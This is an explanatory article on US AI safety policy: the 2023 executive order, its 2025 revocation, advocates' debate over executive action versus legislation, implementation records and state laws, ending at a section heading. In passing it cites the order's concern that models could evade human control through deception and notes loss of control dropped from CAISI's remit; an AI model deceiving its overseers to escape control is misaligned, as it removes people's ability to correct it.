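# How AI safety advocates tried to make US AI governance last after the 2025 reversal

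## What the United States did about AI safety by executive order, and how it was undone in 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, was the main federal policy on AI safety in the United States until President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. AI safety here means preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, for example when a model helps someone make a biological weapon or its operators lose control of it.

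AI safety advocates, the people and groups who press for public policy against such risks, have since debated what to ask for instead. They mainly want durable policy, meaning policy that is still in force, funded and carried out after control of the government changes hands. Their arguments depend on what the order contained and who can cancel which policies.

### What the 2023 order required

The executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was very broad. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and sets out eight principles. The first is safety and security, and the other seven cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

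Section 4.2 of the order affected AI developers most directly. In it, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company building, or intending to build, a "dual-use foundation model". He defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

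It is hard to know before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order also had a cruder test. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, an operation being roughly one addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

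Developers had to report their training plans and the security around them. They also had to report who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

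Biden based these demands on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Some Republicans in Congress thought this was a misuse of the act. He also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to direct the Commerce Department to propose a related requirement, that American cloud-computing companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

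The order also assigned work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets measurement and technical standards. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, adapt its existing risk-management and secure-software guides to generative AI, and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

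Much of the rest of the order assigned tasks to agencies. Regulators of critical infrastructure had to assess AI risks in their sectors every year. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, wrote two memos under the order, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The first restricted uses that could affect people's rights or safety.

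Very little of the order bound private companies. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, is titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* and classes it as applying primarily to government. Section 4.2 was the main exception, but it only required developers to report information, not to pass a test or get permission before release. A company could have told the Commerce Department that its model gave useful help with bioweapons and then released the model anyway.

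The Commerce Department proposed two regulations that would have given reporting requirements a firmer basis, one for cloud providers in January 2024 and one for AI models and computing clusters that September. Neither was final when Biden left office, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. His administration had separately negotiated voluntary commitments with sixteen AI companies on matters such as outside security testing and watermarking. These were public promises that no law required the companies to keep.

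### How Trump reversed it

The repeal was predictable, because Trump and his party had promised it during the campaign. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, less than two months after Biden signed the order, Trump said he would cancel it on his first day in office (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise in its platform on 8 July 2024, in a two-sentence passage between the ones on cryptocurrency and space travel. It called the order "dangerous", said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and proposed instead AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". AI was not among the platform's twenty headline promises.

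Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 with one line in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The line is the 59th in a list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that the document cancels. In the opening statement of purpose, Trump complained about diversity programs, the border and climate policy but did not mention AI. Why he wanted the AI order revoked is disputed.

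The same day, Trump froze federal rulemaking, which stopped both of the Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rules. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, noted that one of Biden's AI orders, the January 2025 order on energy and data centers, survived, and suggested that this might be because Trump wanted the industry to grow.

Three days later, on 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump told his advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under the 2023 order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered the new policy. He gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos and his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. Fortune (2025)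 reported that the order did not specify which existing policies were holding AI back.

This second order probably mattered more than the first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* pointed out that agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden set them. Revoking his order therefore changed little by itself, but the second order called for a review of what those tasks had produced.

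Vice President JD Vance then presented the new position abroad, in a speech on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to a 2023 conference with "safety" in its title. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". His most widely repeated line, which The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* put at the top of its own transcript, was that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion piece, also quotes Vance saying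 that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window".

As a formality, Trump notified Congress of the revocation on 17 March in a letter, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The statutes he cited included the emergency-powers act on which Biden's cloud-computing provisions were based.

The last step came on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside NIST that tested advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department had set up the institute under its own existing authority, so revoking the 2023 order did not abolish it. People often assume that the order created the institute, which the Biden administration announced a day after the order. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained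 of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

CAISI's assigned tasks were more moderate than the quotation suggests. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for back doors in foreign systems. It also had to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, judged that much of the work would stay the same, and cited the journalist Garrison Lovely's observation that the list omits loss of control. The omission is significant because Biden's definition of a dual-use model included evasion of human control as one of its three dangers.

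Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded favorably to the renaming. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him describing it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The center's task list supports that description on testing for weapons and cyber risks.

### Who can undo what

Trump could do most of this alone because Biden had acted by executive order. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a legal primer for Congress, explains that a president may revoke any earlier president's order, and that Congress can nullify an order that rests on power it delegated. Congress can also ratify an order by statute, but it never did so for Biden's. The Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies follow set steps before they regulate, does not directly govern the president, so he has no duty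 to give notice or hear comments before changing or revoking an order, whether his own or a predecessor's.

Presidents have repeatedly revoked and reinstated some executive orders over decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) cites a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush requiring federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009, each within about a month of taking office.

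Other instruments are harder to undo. The table covers only formal repeal, but a president who dislikes a statute may also try to leave it unfunded or unenforced.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Any later president, alone; Congress, where it delegated the power; courts | For a president, a signature |
| Agency guidance | The agency that wrote it, often on White House instructions | Usually a new memo |
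| Final regulation | The agency; Congress; courts | Usually the agency must propose the repeal, take public comment and give reasons that survive a lawsuit. Congress has a fast procedure for canceling recent rules |
| Contract term | The agency and the company together; the agency alone, if it ends the contract | An amendment or a termination. The agency can also leave the term out of its next contract |
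| Federal statute | Congress; courts, if it violates the Constitution | A new statute, which usually needs 60 of 100 senators to get to a vote, and then the president's signature or a two-thirds override |
| State statute | The state's own lawmakers; Congress; courts | A new state law, or a federal law that displaces it |
| Company promise | The company, alone | A decision by its management |

The top and bottom rows both describe policies that one party can end without anyone else's agreement. The 2023 order and the companies' voluntary commitments were both of this type. The law firm Quarles wrote in *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI* that the practical effect of those commitments was unclear once Biden had left office.

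A regulation gets the protection in the third row only once it is final. The two Commerce Department rules were still proposals, so a general freeze was enough to stop them. Congress can displace state statutes by passing federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Republicans in Congress were already working on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation the week Lutnick renamed the institute.

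### The advocates and the lessons they drew

AI safety advocates are a small and fairly new lobby, and they do not agree on how far government should go. The main groups are these:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson's group, is a Washington nonprofit that lobbies on AI and other emerging technologies.
- The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco research nonprofit with a political arm, best known for a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.
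- The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- Encode began as a student organization and campaigns for state and federal bills.
- The Secure AI Project works largely on state legislation.
- PauseAI is a grassroots movement that wants to halt the development of more powerful models.
- The Alliance for Secure AI launched in June 2025.
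- The Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, closed that same week for lack of money.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are not advocates in this sense, though they sometimes take the same side. Anthropic, for example, lobbied against the moratorium on state laws.

Advocates concluded from 2025 that they should pass safety laws in the states, codify federal bodies such as CAISI in statute so that only another statute can abolish them, and put safety conditions into government procurement. They also concluded that they should argue for AI safety as a matter of national security and win support in both parties before the next change of government. They have not settled whether the 2023 order was worth pursuing.

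## The view that an executive order was the wrong instrument

Jason Green-Lowe has argued in detail that AI safety advocates were wrong to back the 2023 order. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington lobbying group that closed in June 2025. That spring he began publishing *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a sequence of seven posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. The posts are mostly about money and staffing, but he criticized the order in the comments under the fourth one, in a debate with several readers.

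Part of Green-Lowe's case is about durability. In *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, he explained that the Center concentrated on Congress rather than the White House because Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. Even a policy that lasts fifteen months could be better than none, but in the comments he made the stronger claim that the order hurt the chances of something better.

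### Green-Lowe's argument

"By definition, an executive order is not bipartisan," Green-Lowe wrote. He thought it careless to push for a policy that only one party supported, no matter how technocratic its contents, and argued that advocates should first have found at least some Republicans willing to endorse their proposals in public. His standing advice was to insist on co-sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorsed, and he complained that the movement ignored this between 2022 and 2024.

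He did not object to pressing members of Congress to move faster. But he thought that if they refused, advocates had to accept the answer, however worried they were about the near future, because trying to get around legislators would "quickly and predictably backfire". In his view, advocates who took their ideas to the Biden administration were going behind legislators' backs.

Opponents of the order described it in similar terms. The Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025) has Biden trying to "single-handedly regulate AI". The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrating the end of an order that "the AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place". ("Decels" is slang for people who want to slow AI down.)

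Green-Lowe thought advocates got very little in return. In his view, reports on red-team tests were nice to have but could not stop a release. The Center's own model bill would have required frontier developers to submit to private audits and let a new federal office block a release if it found the audit inadequate. Only Congress could create such a system, so any large reduction in risk depended on later laws. Green-Lowe thought that acting through the president alone had "some tendency" to make those laws harder to pass, and he could not see what the overall plan was.

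The drawback looks larger because his plan for passing such laws required both parties to be willing to listen to advocates when a crisis came. He was not especially optimistic that Congress would pass the Center's bill in normal times. The plan was to have the text drafted and the relationships in place, then wait for mass public support or a crisis, as when the September 11 attacks led to the PATRIOT Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank banking law.

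### Which parts of the argument hold up

The claim that the order did little directly is sound. One commenter replied that a company that must report bad results has a reason to avoid them. That is fair, but this incentive only makes a small effect somewhat bigger.

A president can sign an executive order without seeking the other party's votes, whereas the sponsor of a Senate bill usually has to seek them. But an order is not partisan by definition. Members of the other party can endorse it, and in January 2025 Trump left Biden's order on data centers in place.

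It is also doubtful that Congress had rejected the idea, since it had not voted on it. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes Biden's reliance on executive power to Congress's inability to agree on legislation. Green-Lowe himself blamed that Congress's inactivity mainly on wars, leadership struggles, the budget and the election. Senators have less reason to resent a president for imposing a policy they never got round to deciding on than for imposing one they had rejected, although some Republicans did resent Biden's use of the Defense Production Act.

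Advocates had at least one possible way to get Republicans on record before the order. In September 2023, a month before Biden signed it, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a one-page framework for regulating AI. By Green-Lowe's account, however, the two senators had still not turned it into a bill by May 2025. The Center published its own model bill in April 2024, six months after the order. Green-Lowe also says that Congress was alarmed about AI in the spring of 2023 and that the movement wasted the opportunity because it had no concrete policy to offer. In October 2023, then, the alternative to the order was probably some years of work toward a bipartisan bill.

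The most important step is the claim that the order made later laws harder to pass, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Let *a* be the risk that the order itself removed and *b* the risk that a strong follow-up law would remove. Let *p* be the chance of getting that law without the order, and *q* the chance with it. Leaving other effects aside, the order was a mistake if

*b* × (*p* − *q*) > *a*.

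Suppose the law would be worth twenty times as much as the order. Then the order did net harm if it cut the law's chances by more than five percentage points. That is a fairly small drop, so the argument deserves to be taken seriously. But if the law had only a 2% chance, no order could have lowered it by five points. The argument therefore depends on two empirical claims. Congress must have been reasonably open to a strong law at some point, perhaps after a crisis, and the order must have made it noticeably less open.

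Green-Lowe himself thought the damage was fairly mild. He sided with a reader who doubted another commenter's claim that Biden's adoption of the advocates' ideas was enough by itself to create "lasting Republican opposition" to something that had been pretty neutral. He attributed the opposition mostly to a general hostility to regulation and a desire to reject everything Biden had done. Even in 2025, the Republican staffers he met were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI and were waiting to see what Trump's official position would be. If he was right, much of the opposition would have existed without the order, and the rest was shallow.

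He also gave a general reason for doubting that the order caused the opposition. In the fourth post, he rejected the idea that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had created its own opponents. He argued that opposition shows up after a bill because that is when people notice it, and that it would have shown up whenever advocates introduced one. The same could be true of the 2023 order. The best way to reconcile the two positions is to separate kinds of opposition. Technology companies will fight costly rules under any president, but whether Republicans see AI safety as a Democratic cause may well depend on who adopts it first.

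Another gap in this view is that Biden might well have signed a similar order without any lobbying from safety advocates, since much of it had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In that case, advocates were only choosing whether to get safety provisions into it. Staying out would have associated their cause less closely with Biden, but it would not have spared them a Republican campaign against his AI policy. Gourley's post suggests that some opponents gave advocates much of the credit for the order, but that is weak evidence about who wrote which parts.

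### Asking whether the effect is positive

Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, raised a more general version of this worry in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2024, before Trump revoked the order. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and much of the early money for AI safety came from it.)

Ngo divided the history of AI safety into three waves. From about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the basic ideas. In the second wave, they started organizations and funded projects. It made sense to think like a startup investor then, because a failed project loses only what went into it and one big success can make up for many failures. In the third wave, the movement began to influence national governments. Ngo argued that the investor's attitude stops working at this stage because someone who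 shapes AI regulation can do enormous harm as well as enormous good, and so has to make sure their effect is positive, not just large.

He used environmentalism as a warning. He claimed, "somewhat controversially", that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, though he credited them with steering a lot of money into solar energy. He also told the audience to discount his more provocative slides by about a fifth. He thought AI safety advocates could do comparable damage, for instance through badly designed rules that hinder safety techniques, or by centralizing control over AI. He wanted the movement to get much better at thinking about the political forces that will shape the next few decades.

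By Ngo's standard, advocates in 2023 should have asked how Republicans would treat safety testing once it was associated with Biden. That was a good question, but few people could have answered it confidently at the time, and waiting had risks too. The standard also doesn't automatically favor statutes. If a policy might turn out to be harmful, the next president's ability to cancel it in a day is an advantage. Ngo complained about an environmental law that he said was still the biggest obstacle to building clean energy in America. A law can remain an obstacle for that long only because Congress so rarely repeals anything, and Green-Lowe was counting on that same durability.

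Green-Lowe worried much less about doing harm. He argued that any of a wide range of AI safety rules would be better than the status quo, and that anyone who disagreed should at least name a specific drawback, though he named one himself for the 2023 order.

### Too few advocates

Working through Congress takes lobbyists, and Green-Lowe thought the movement had far too few. In the third post of the sequence, he estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

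He got these figures from organizations' public websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with titles like "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or similar jobs as advocates. He divided managers and support staff by what their organizations did. He left out government employees, most professors and students, and everyone working on technical AI safety.

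The method is rough. Green-Lowe admitted to making snap judgments about who worked on AI governance at all, and he did not publish the list, partly because some organizations prefer to keep a low profile. Still, the result is fairly robust. He excluded the ten people at his own organization because he expected them to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and counting them as researchers would raise it to 4.0. When he allowed for researchers who also brief officials, he got roughly 180 to 65, or 2.8. A bigger limitation is that he counted in 2025, so the figures don't directly measure who was available in 2023, when the Biden administration was drafting the order.

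Green-Lowe explained why the ratio matters by comparing the movement to a building site. One surveyor is a great help to a thousand carpenters, but if only two people are on the site, neither should be surveying full-time. In a later comment, he applied this to AI, arguing that someone who writes the 200th study of its risks has little leverage if there are only 60 advocates to use it. The analogy is reasonable but incomplete, because one well-drafted bill can serve every advocate at once. Green-Lowe also complained that hardly anyone was drafting bills.

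The shortage may help explain why the order appealed to advocates as a route their staff could manage. A movement made up mostly of researchers is well suited to advising a friendly administration on testing standards and computing thresholds, but poorly suited to winning sixty votes in the Senate.

### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy itself tried the alternative, legislation, for two years. It started in 2023 with a team of volunteers and told policymakers openly that it was worried about human extinction. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills. None of those bills passed, though that Congress passed very few bills. The center had also rewritten its model bill to appeal more to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

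The Center then ran short of money. It needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, a major source of money for AI safety work. Donors told him other groups were more cost-effective, but he said they couldn't or wouldn't explain how they had measured this. He thought they had given far too much weight to one early leader's loss of interest in the project.

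A former colleague accepted more of the blame on the Center's behalf, saying it had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Disagreements over direction also contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The same colleague thought funders set the bar for advocacy too high, partly because they feared it would make AI safety a partisan issue. Tax law is another obstacle because gifts to lobbying groups of this type are not deductible and many foundations cannot make them.

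So the closure is weak evidence about whether Congress would have responded to the approach. The Center closed because it could not find enough funders in 2025, and the colleague admits that nobody really knows how much effect it had on legislators. The closure does show that working patiently through Congress requires funders who will pay for years of meetings that produce no law.

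## The view that the order was worth issuing even though it was revoked

The case for the 2023 order begins with the lack of alternatives. Its defenders can agree with Green-Lowe that a strong law would have been worth much more, but question whether one could have won enough votes to pass.

Americans for Responsible Innovation helped lead a coalition of more than 45 groups, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that asked Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute into law. Members of both parties sponsored bills to do it, but none was enacted before that Congress ended in January 2025. The bills failed even though the institute could only test models whose developers agreed, so a federal office with the power to block releases had poor prospects, at least without a crisis.

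An executive order was also a quick way to act. Eighty-eight days after Biden signed his, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning the most capable models, according to the Federal Register (2024). Trump has since acted the same way, signing an AI order on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026).

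One of the readers who debated Green-Lowe gave another reason, saying the order had made the companies' internal safety tests more visible and had made it more respectable to talk about regulating how companies train models as well as how they release them.

### Why a duty to report might reduce risk

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a more general version of the same reader's other argument, that having to report bad results gives a company a reason to reduce them. It points out that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer can use the document in court. A company with no duty to keep records therefore has a reason to document as little as possible about its risks. If it has to record a danger, it also has to worry that someone will ask why it did nothing.

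Casper and his co-authors also distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a nutrition label requirement is the second. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing rules like bans, but they think it is a reason to hurry with rules like labeling, which produce the missing evidence. Biden's reporting duty was much more like a labeling rule. That partly answers the complaint that it could not stop a release, because a government needs to know what a model can do before it tries to stop its release.

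The incentive argument only partly fits the 2023 order, though. Casper and colleagues think documentation changes behavior when outsiders can examine it, and they want courts to be able to compare different developers' records. Under the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department normally had to keep the companies' reports confidential. A company with alarming test results would have had to explain them only to some officials, who had no power under the order to block the model. This would have put some pressure on the company, but much less than the argument depends on. The secrecy also means that outsiders can't check whether any company made a model safer because of the reports.

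### How much of the order agencies carried out

According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies completed every action due in the first year on schedule, more than a hundred in all.

Outside checks support much of this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. But GAO chose these requirements because they had clear deliverables, such as setting up a White House AI council and issuing guidance on pay, so they were probably easier to meet than most.

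Researchers at Stanford tried to check more of the order and found it harder. They split it into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence, other than the White House's own fact sheets, that each had been met. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that they could confirm 11 of the 21 tasks the White House called complete at 90 days, and 49 of 69 at 180 days. The remaining tasks may also have been finished, since the Stanford team had to rely on what was public, while GAO could ask agencies for documents.

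The record looks better compared with earlier efforts. In 2022, Stanford researchers found weak and inconsistent implementation of a 2020 statute and two orders from Trump's first term, all on AI in government or American leadership in AI. In December 2023, the auditors reported that OMB had still not written required guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI. Three months later, working under a deadline set by Biden's order, OMB issued its memo on how agencies should use AI. So an executive order with deadlines and a president's attention achieved something that earlier law had not.

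None of these counts measures how much safer anyone became. Many of the tasks were reports, plans and committees.

### What became of the results

The table lists the main results that bear on severe risks or on the government's ability to manage AI.

| Result | By January 2025 | Afterwards | Did it depend on the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | Companies had answered the survey, and Commerce had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports | Trump's regulatory freeze stopped the rule | The instruction did, but the legal power did not |
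| NIST guidance | NIST had published guides on generative AI and dual-use models | Trump's 2025 action plan told NIST to cut references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main risk framework | The deadlines did, but NIST's authority did not |
| Testing agreements | Two developers had signed, and the AI Safety Institute had begun testing new models before their release | Lutnick kept voluntary agreements among the tasks of the renamed center, CAISI | No |
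| OMB's two memos | OMB had issued both | OMB replaced both in April 2025 but kept many of the structures | Partly, since OMB already owed agencies guidance |
| Screening of DNA orders | The White House had finished a framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA | In May 2025 Trump told his science office to revise or replace it | Yes |
| AI staff | Agencies had hired more than 250 specialists | Most were gone by April 2025 | Mostly |

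The staff were the clearest loss. The Biden administration had planned to hire many more, and Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* cites an April 2024 projection of 750 hires in AI and supporting jobs by September 2025. Instead, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) reported that Trump had fired most of the specialists already in place. According to The Independent, a recruiter who had helped hire about 250 of them estimated that around 10 percent were still there. These figures come from former officials and a recruiter, not from an official count. Recent hires are easy to dismiss because new federal employees usually serve a probationary period with little protection. Lawfare described a plan in February 2025 to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST alone.

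OMB's memos did much better, at least on structure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that the Trump administration's replacements kept many of the structures Biden had set up or expanded. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed a chief AI officer for each agency among the requirements still in force that July. Biden should not get all the credit. Agencies still have to publish inventories of how they use AI, for instance, but Trump first required those in a 2020 order.

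The AI Safety Institute operated under authority the Commerce Department already had, but the order gave it many tasks. By October 2024 it had a consortium of about 280 members and the two testing agreements, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. That month Biden signed a national security memorandum that the White House called the institute's formal charter. But a memorandum of this kind is also a presidential instruction, so a successor can withdraw it as easily as the order.

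Similarly, the power to demand company reports came from the Defense Production Act, and presidents had delegated it to the Commerce Department long before 2023. In principle, a Commerce Secretary could have sent the survey without Biden's order, though it is hard to imagine one doing so unprompted. Trump revoked the instruction to use this power but left the power itself in place.

In response to the survey, the companies told the department about their red-team tests, training plans and computing clusters. Stanford HAI still rated the reporting requirement only "in progress" in mid-2024, partly because the department had not said which companies had to report.

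The proposed rule would have made this routine. The department expected it to apply to between zero and fifteen companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, roughly the working time of two and a half people. But it did not publish the proposal until September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, and it accepted comments until 11 October, less than a month before the election. If it had started in the spring, it might have finished in time, and the Trump administration would then have had to formally repeal the rule. It is fair to criticize the Biden administration for following up the order so slowly, but that does not count against its decision to issue the order.

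### The later life of the 10^26 threshold

The most durable part of the order may be its threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold lost its legal force in January 2025, but California and New York both used it in the safety laws they enacted later that year. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also used it in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025 to set up a federal testing program for advanced models. Hawley is a Republican, so use of the threshold has not been limited to Democrats.

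A compute threshold is appealing partly because developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before they start it. The Commerce Department's unfinished rule also clarified the definition by counting multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. Without that clarification, two counts of the same run could differ by a factor of two.

Casper and colleagues concede that computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a future model below the threshold could be more dangerous than one above it today. And as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross the threshold. They argue that how much such errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. A mistake can do serious harm if it triggers a ban, but if it triggers a report, some company does unnecessary paperwork.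 They add that until governments can evaluate models well, thresholds based on computing power or cost may be the only workable substitute.

It is less clear how much credit the order deserves for the later laws. The European Union put a threshold of 10^25 operations into its AI Act, so the basic idea was not unique to Biden's advisers. American legislators would probably have settled on some amount of computing power without the order. It gave them a specific number and wording they could copy, a modest benefit that revocation did not undo.

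### A worked example

Whether the order was worth issuing depends on whether its benefits outweighed any damage it did to the chances of passing a law. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose it is October 2023. The order will last 15 months if the other party wins the next presidential election, and 63 months, until January 2029, if it does not. At even odds, its expected life is

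0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 63 = 39 months.

Now suppose that a statute would last ten years, or 120 months, and that issuing the order cuts the chance of getting one from 20% to 10%. If the statute would do exactly as much good each month as the order, the expected loss is

(0.20 − 0.10) × 120 = 12 months.

If the order and the statute do equal good each month, the order's benefit is well above the loss, at 39 months to 12. But Green-Lowe wanted a much stronger law. If the statute would do four times as much good each month, the loss equals 48 months of the order, which is more than the 39 gained. The two are equal if the statute is 3.25 times as strong as the order.

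The next table gives the expected loss under other assumptions, measured in months of the order. Issuing the order is the better choice wherever the loss is below 39 months.

| Strength of the statute | Chance falls by 2 points | Chance falls by 5 points | Chance falls by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the order | 2.4 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 times as strong | 9.6 | 24 | 48 |
| 20 times as strong | 48 | 120 | 240 |

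The two durations for the order come from the calendar, and even odds are a reasonable guess for a presidential election a year away. Nobody can estimate the other inputs with much confidence: how likely a statute was, how strong it would have been, how long it would have lasted and how the order affected its chances.

A starting chance of 20% may well be too high, given that Congress did not pass even the bill for the institute. If the chance was really 5%, the order could have lowered it by at most five percentage points. Losing that whole chance would then have outweighed 39 months of the order only if a statute would have been more than 6.5 times as strong as the order.

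The calculation overstates the order's value by treating every month as equally valuable. In September 2024, all or virtually all models in use were still below the order's threshold. A reporting duty is worth more once many models exceed the threshold, and a ten-year statute would have covered more of that period. But the calculation also understates that value by leaving out whatever outlived the order, such as the threshold and the NIST guides.

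The order lasted only 15 months. With the other numbers unchanged, that still beats a loss of 12, but the order would lose to any statute more than 1.25 times as strong. Judging the decision in hindsight is harsh, since nobody in October 2023 knew who would win the 2024 election.

The order may have made a statute more likely, rather than less likely as the example assumes, if a tested reporting system and a ready-made definition made laws easier to write. In that case, there is no loss to weigh against the 39 months. The states that adopted the threshold are some evidence for this, but they are weak evidence about Congress, which was Green-Lowe's concern.

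## Passing safety laws in the states

One reason to pursue AI safety laws in the states is that they have been much easier to pass there than in Congress, as Charlie Bullock (2026) observes in *Congress Should Do Something*. State bills usually face nothing like the Senate's 60-vote hurdle, and in many states one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office. Legislators introduced SB 53, California's AI safety law, in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September.

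A president also can't revoke a state law the way Trump revoked the 2023 order. But a state can still replace its own law with a milder one, as Colorado did with its law on algorithmic bias.

California is also home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). If one of them publishes a safety document online to comply with California law, people everywhere can read it. The company is also unlikely to run safety tests only for its Californian customers. So one state can set terms for much of the industry, at least on matters like testing and disclosure.

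Few people in this debate think fifty sets of rules would be ideal. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators it preferred a federal law but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

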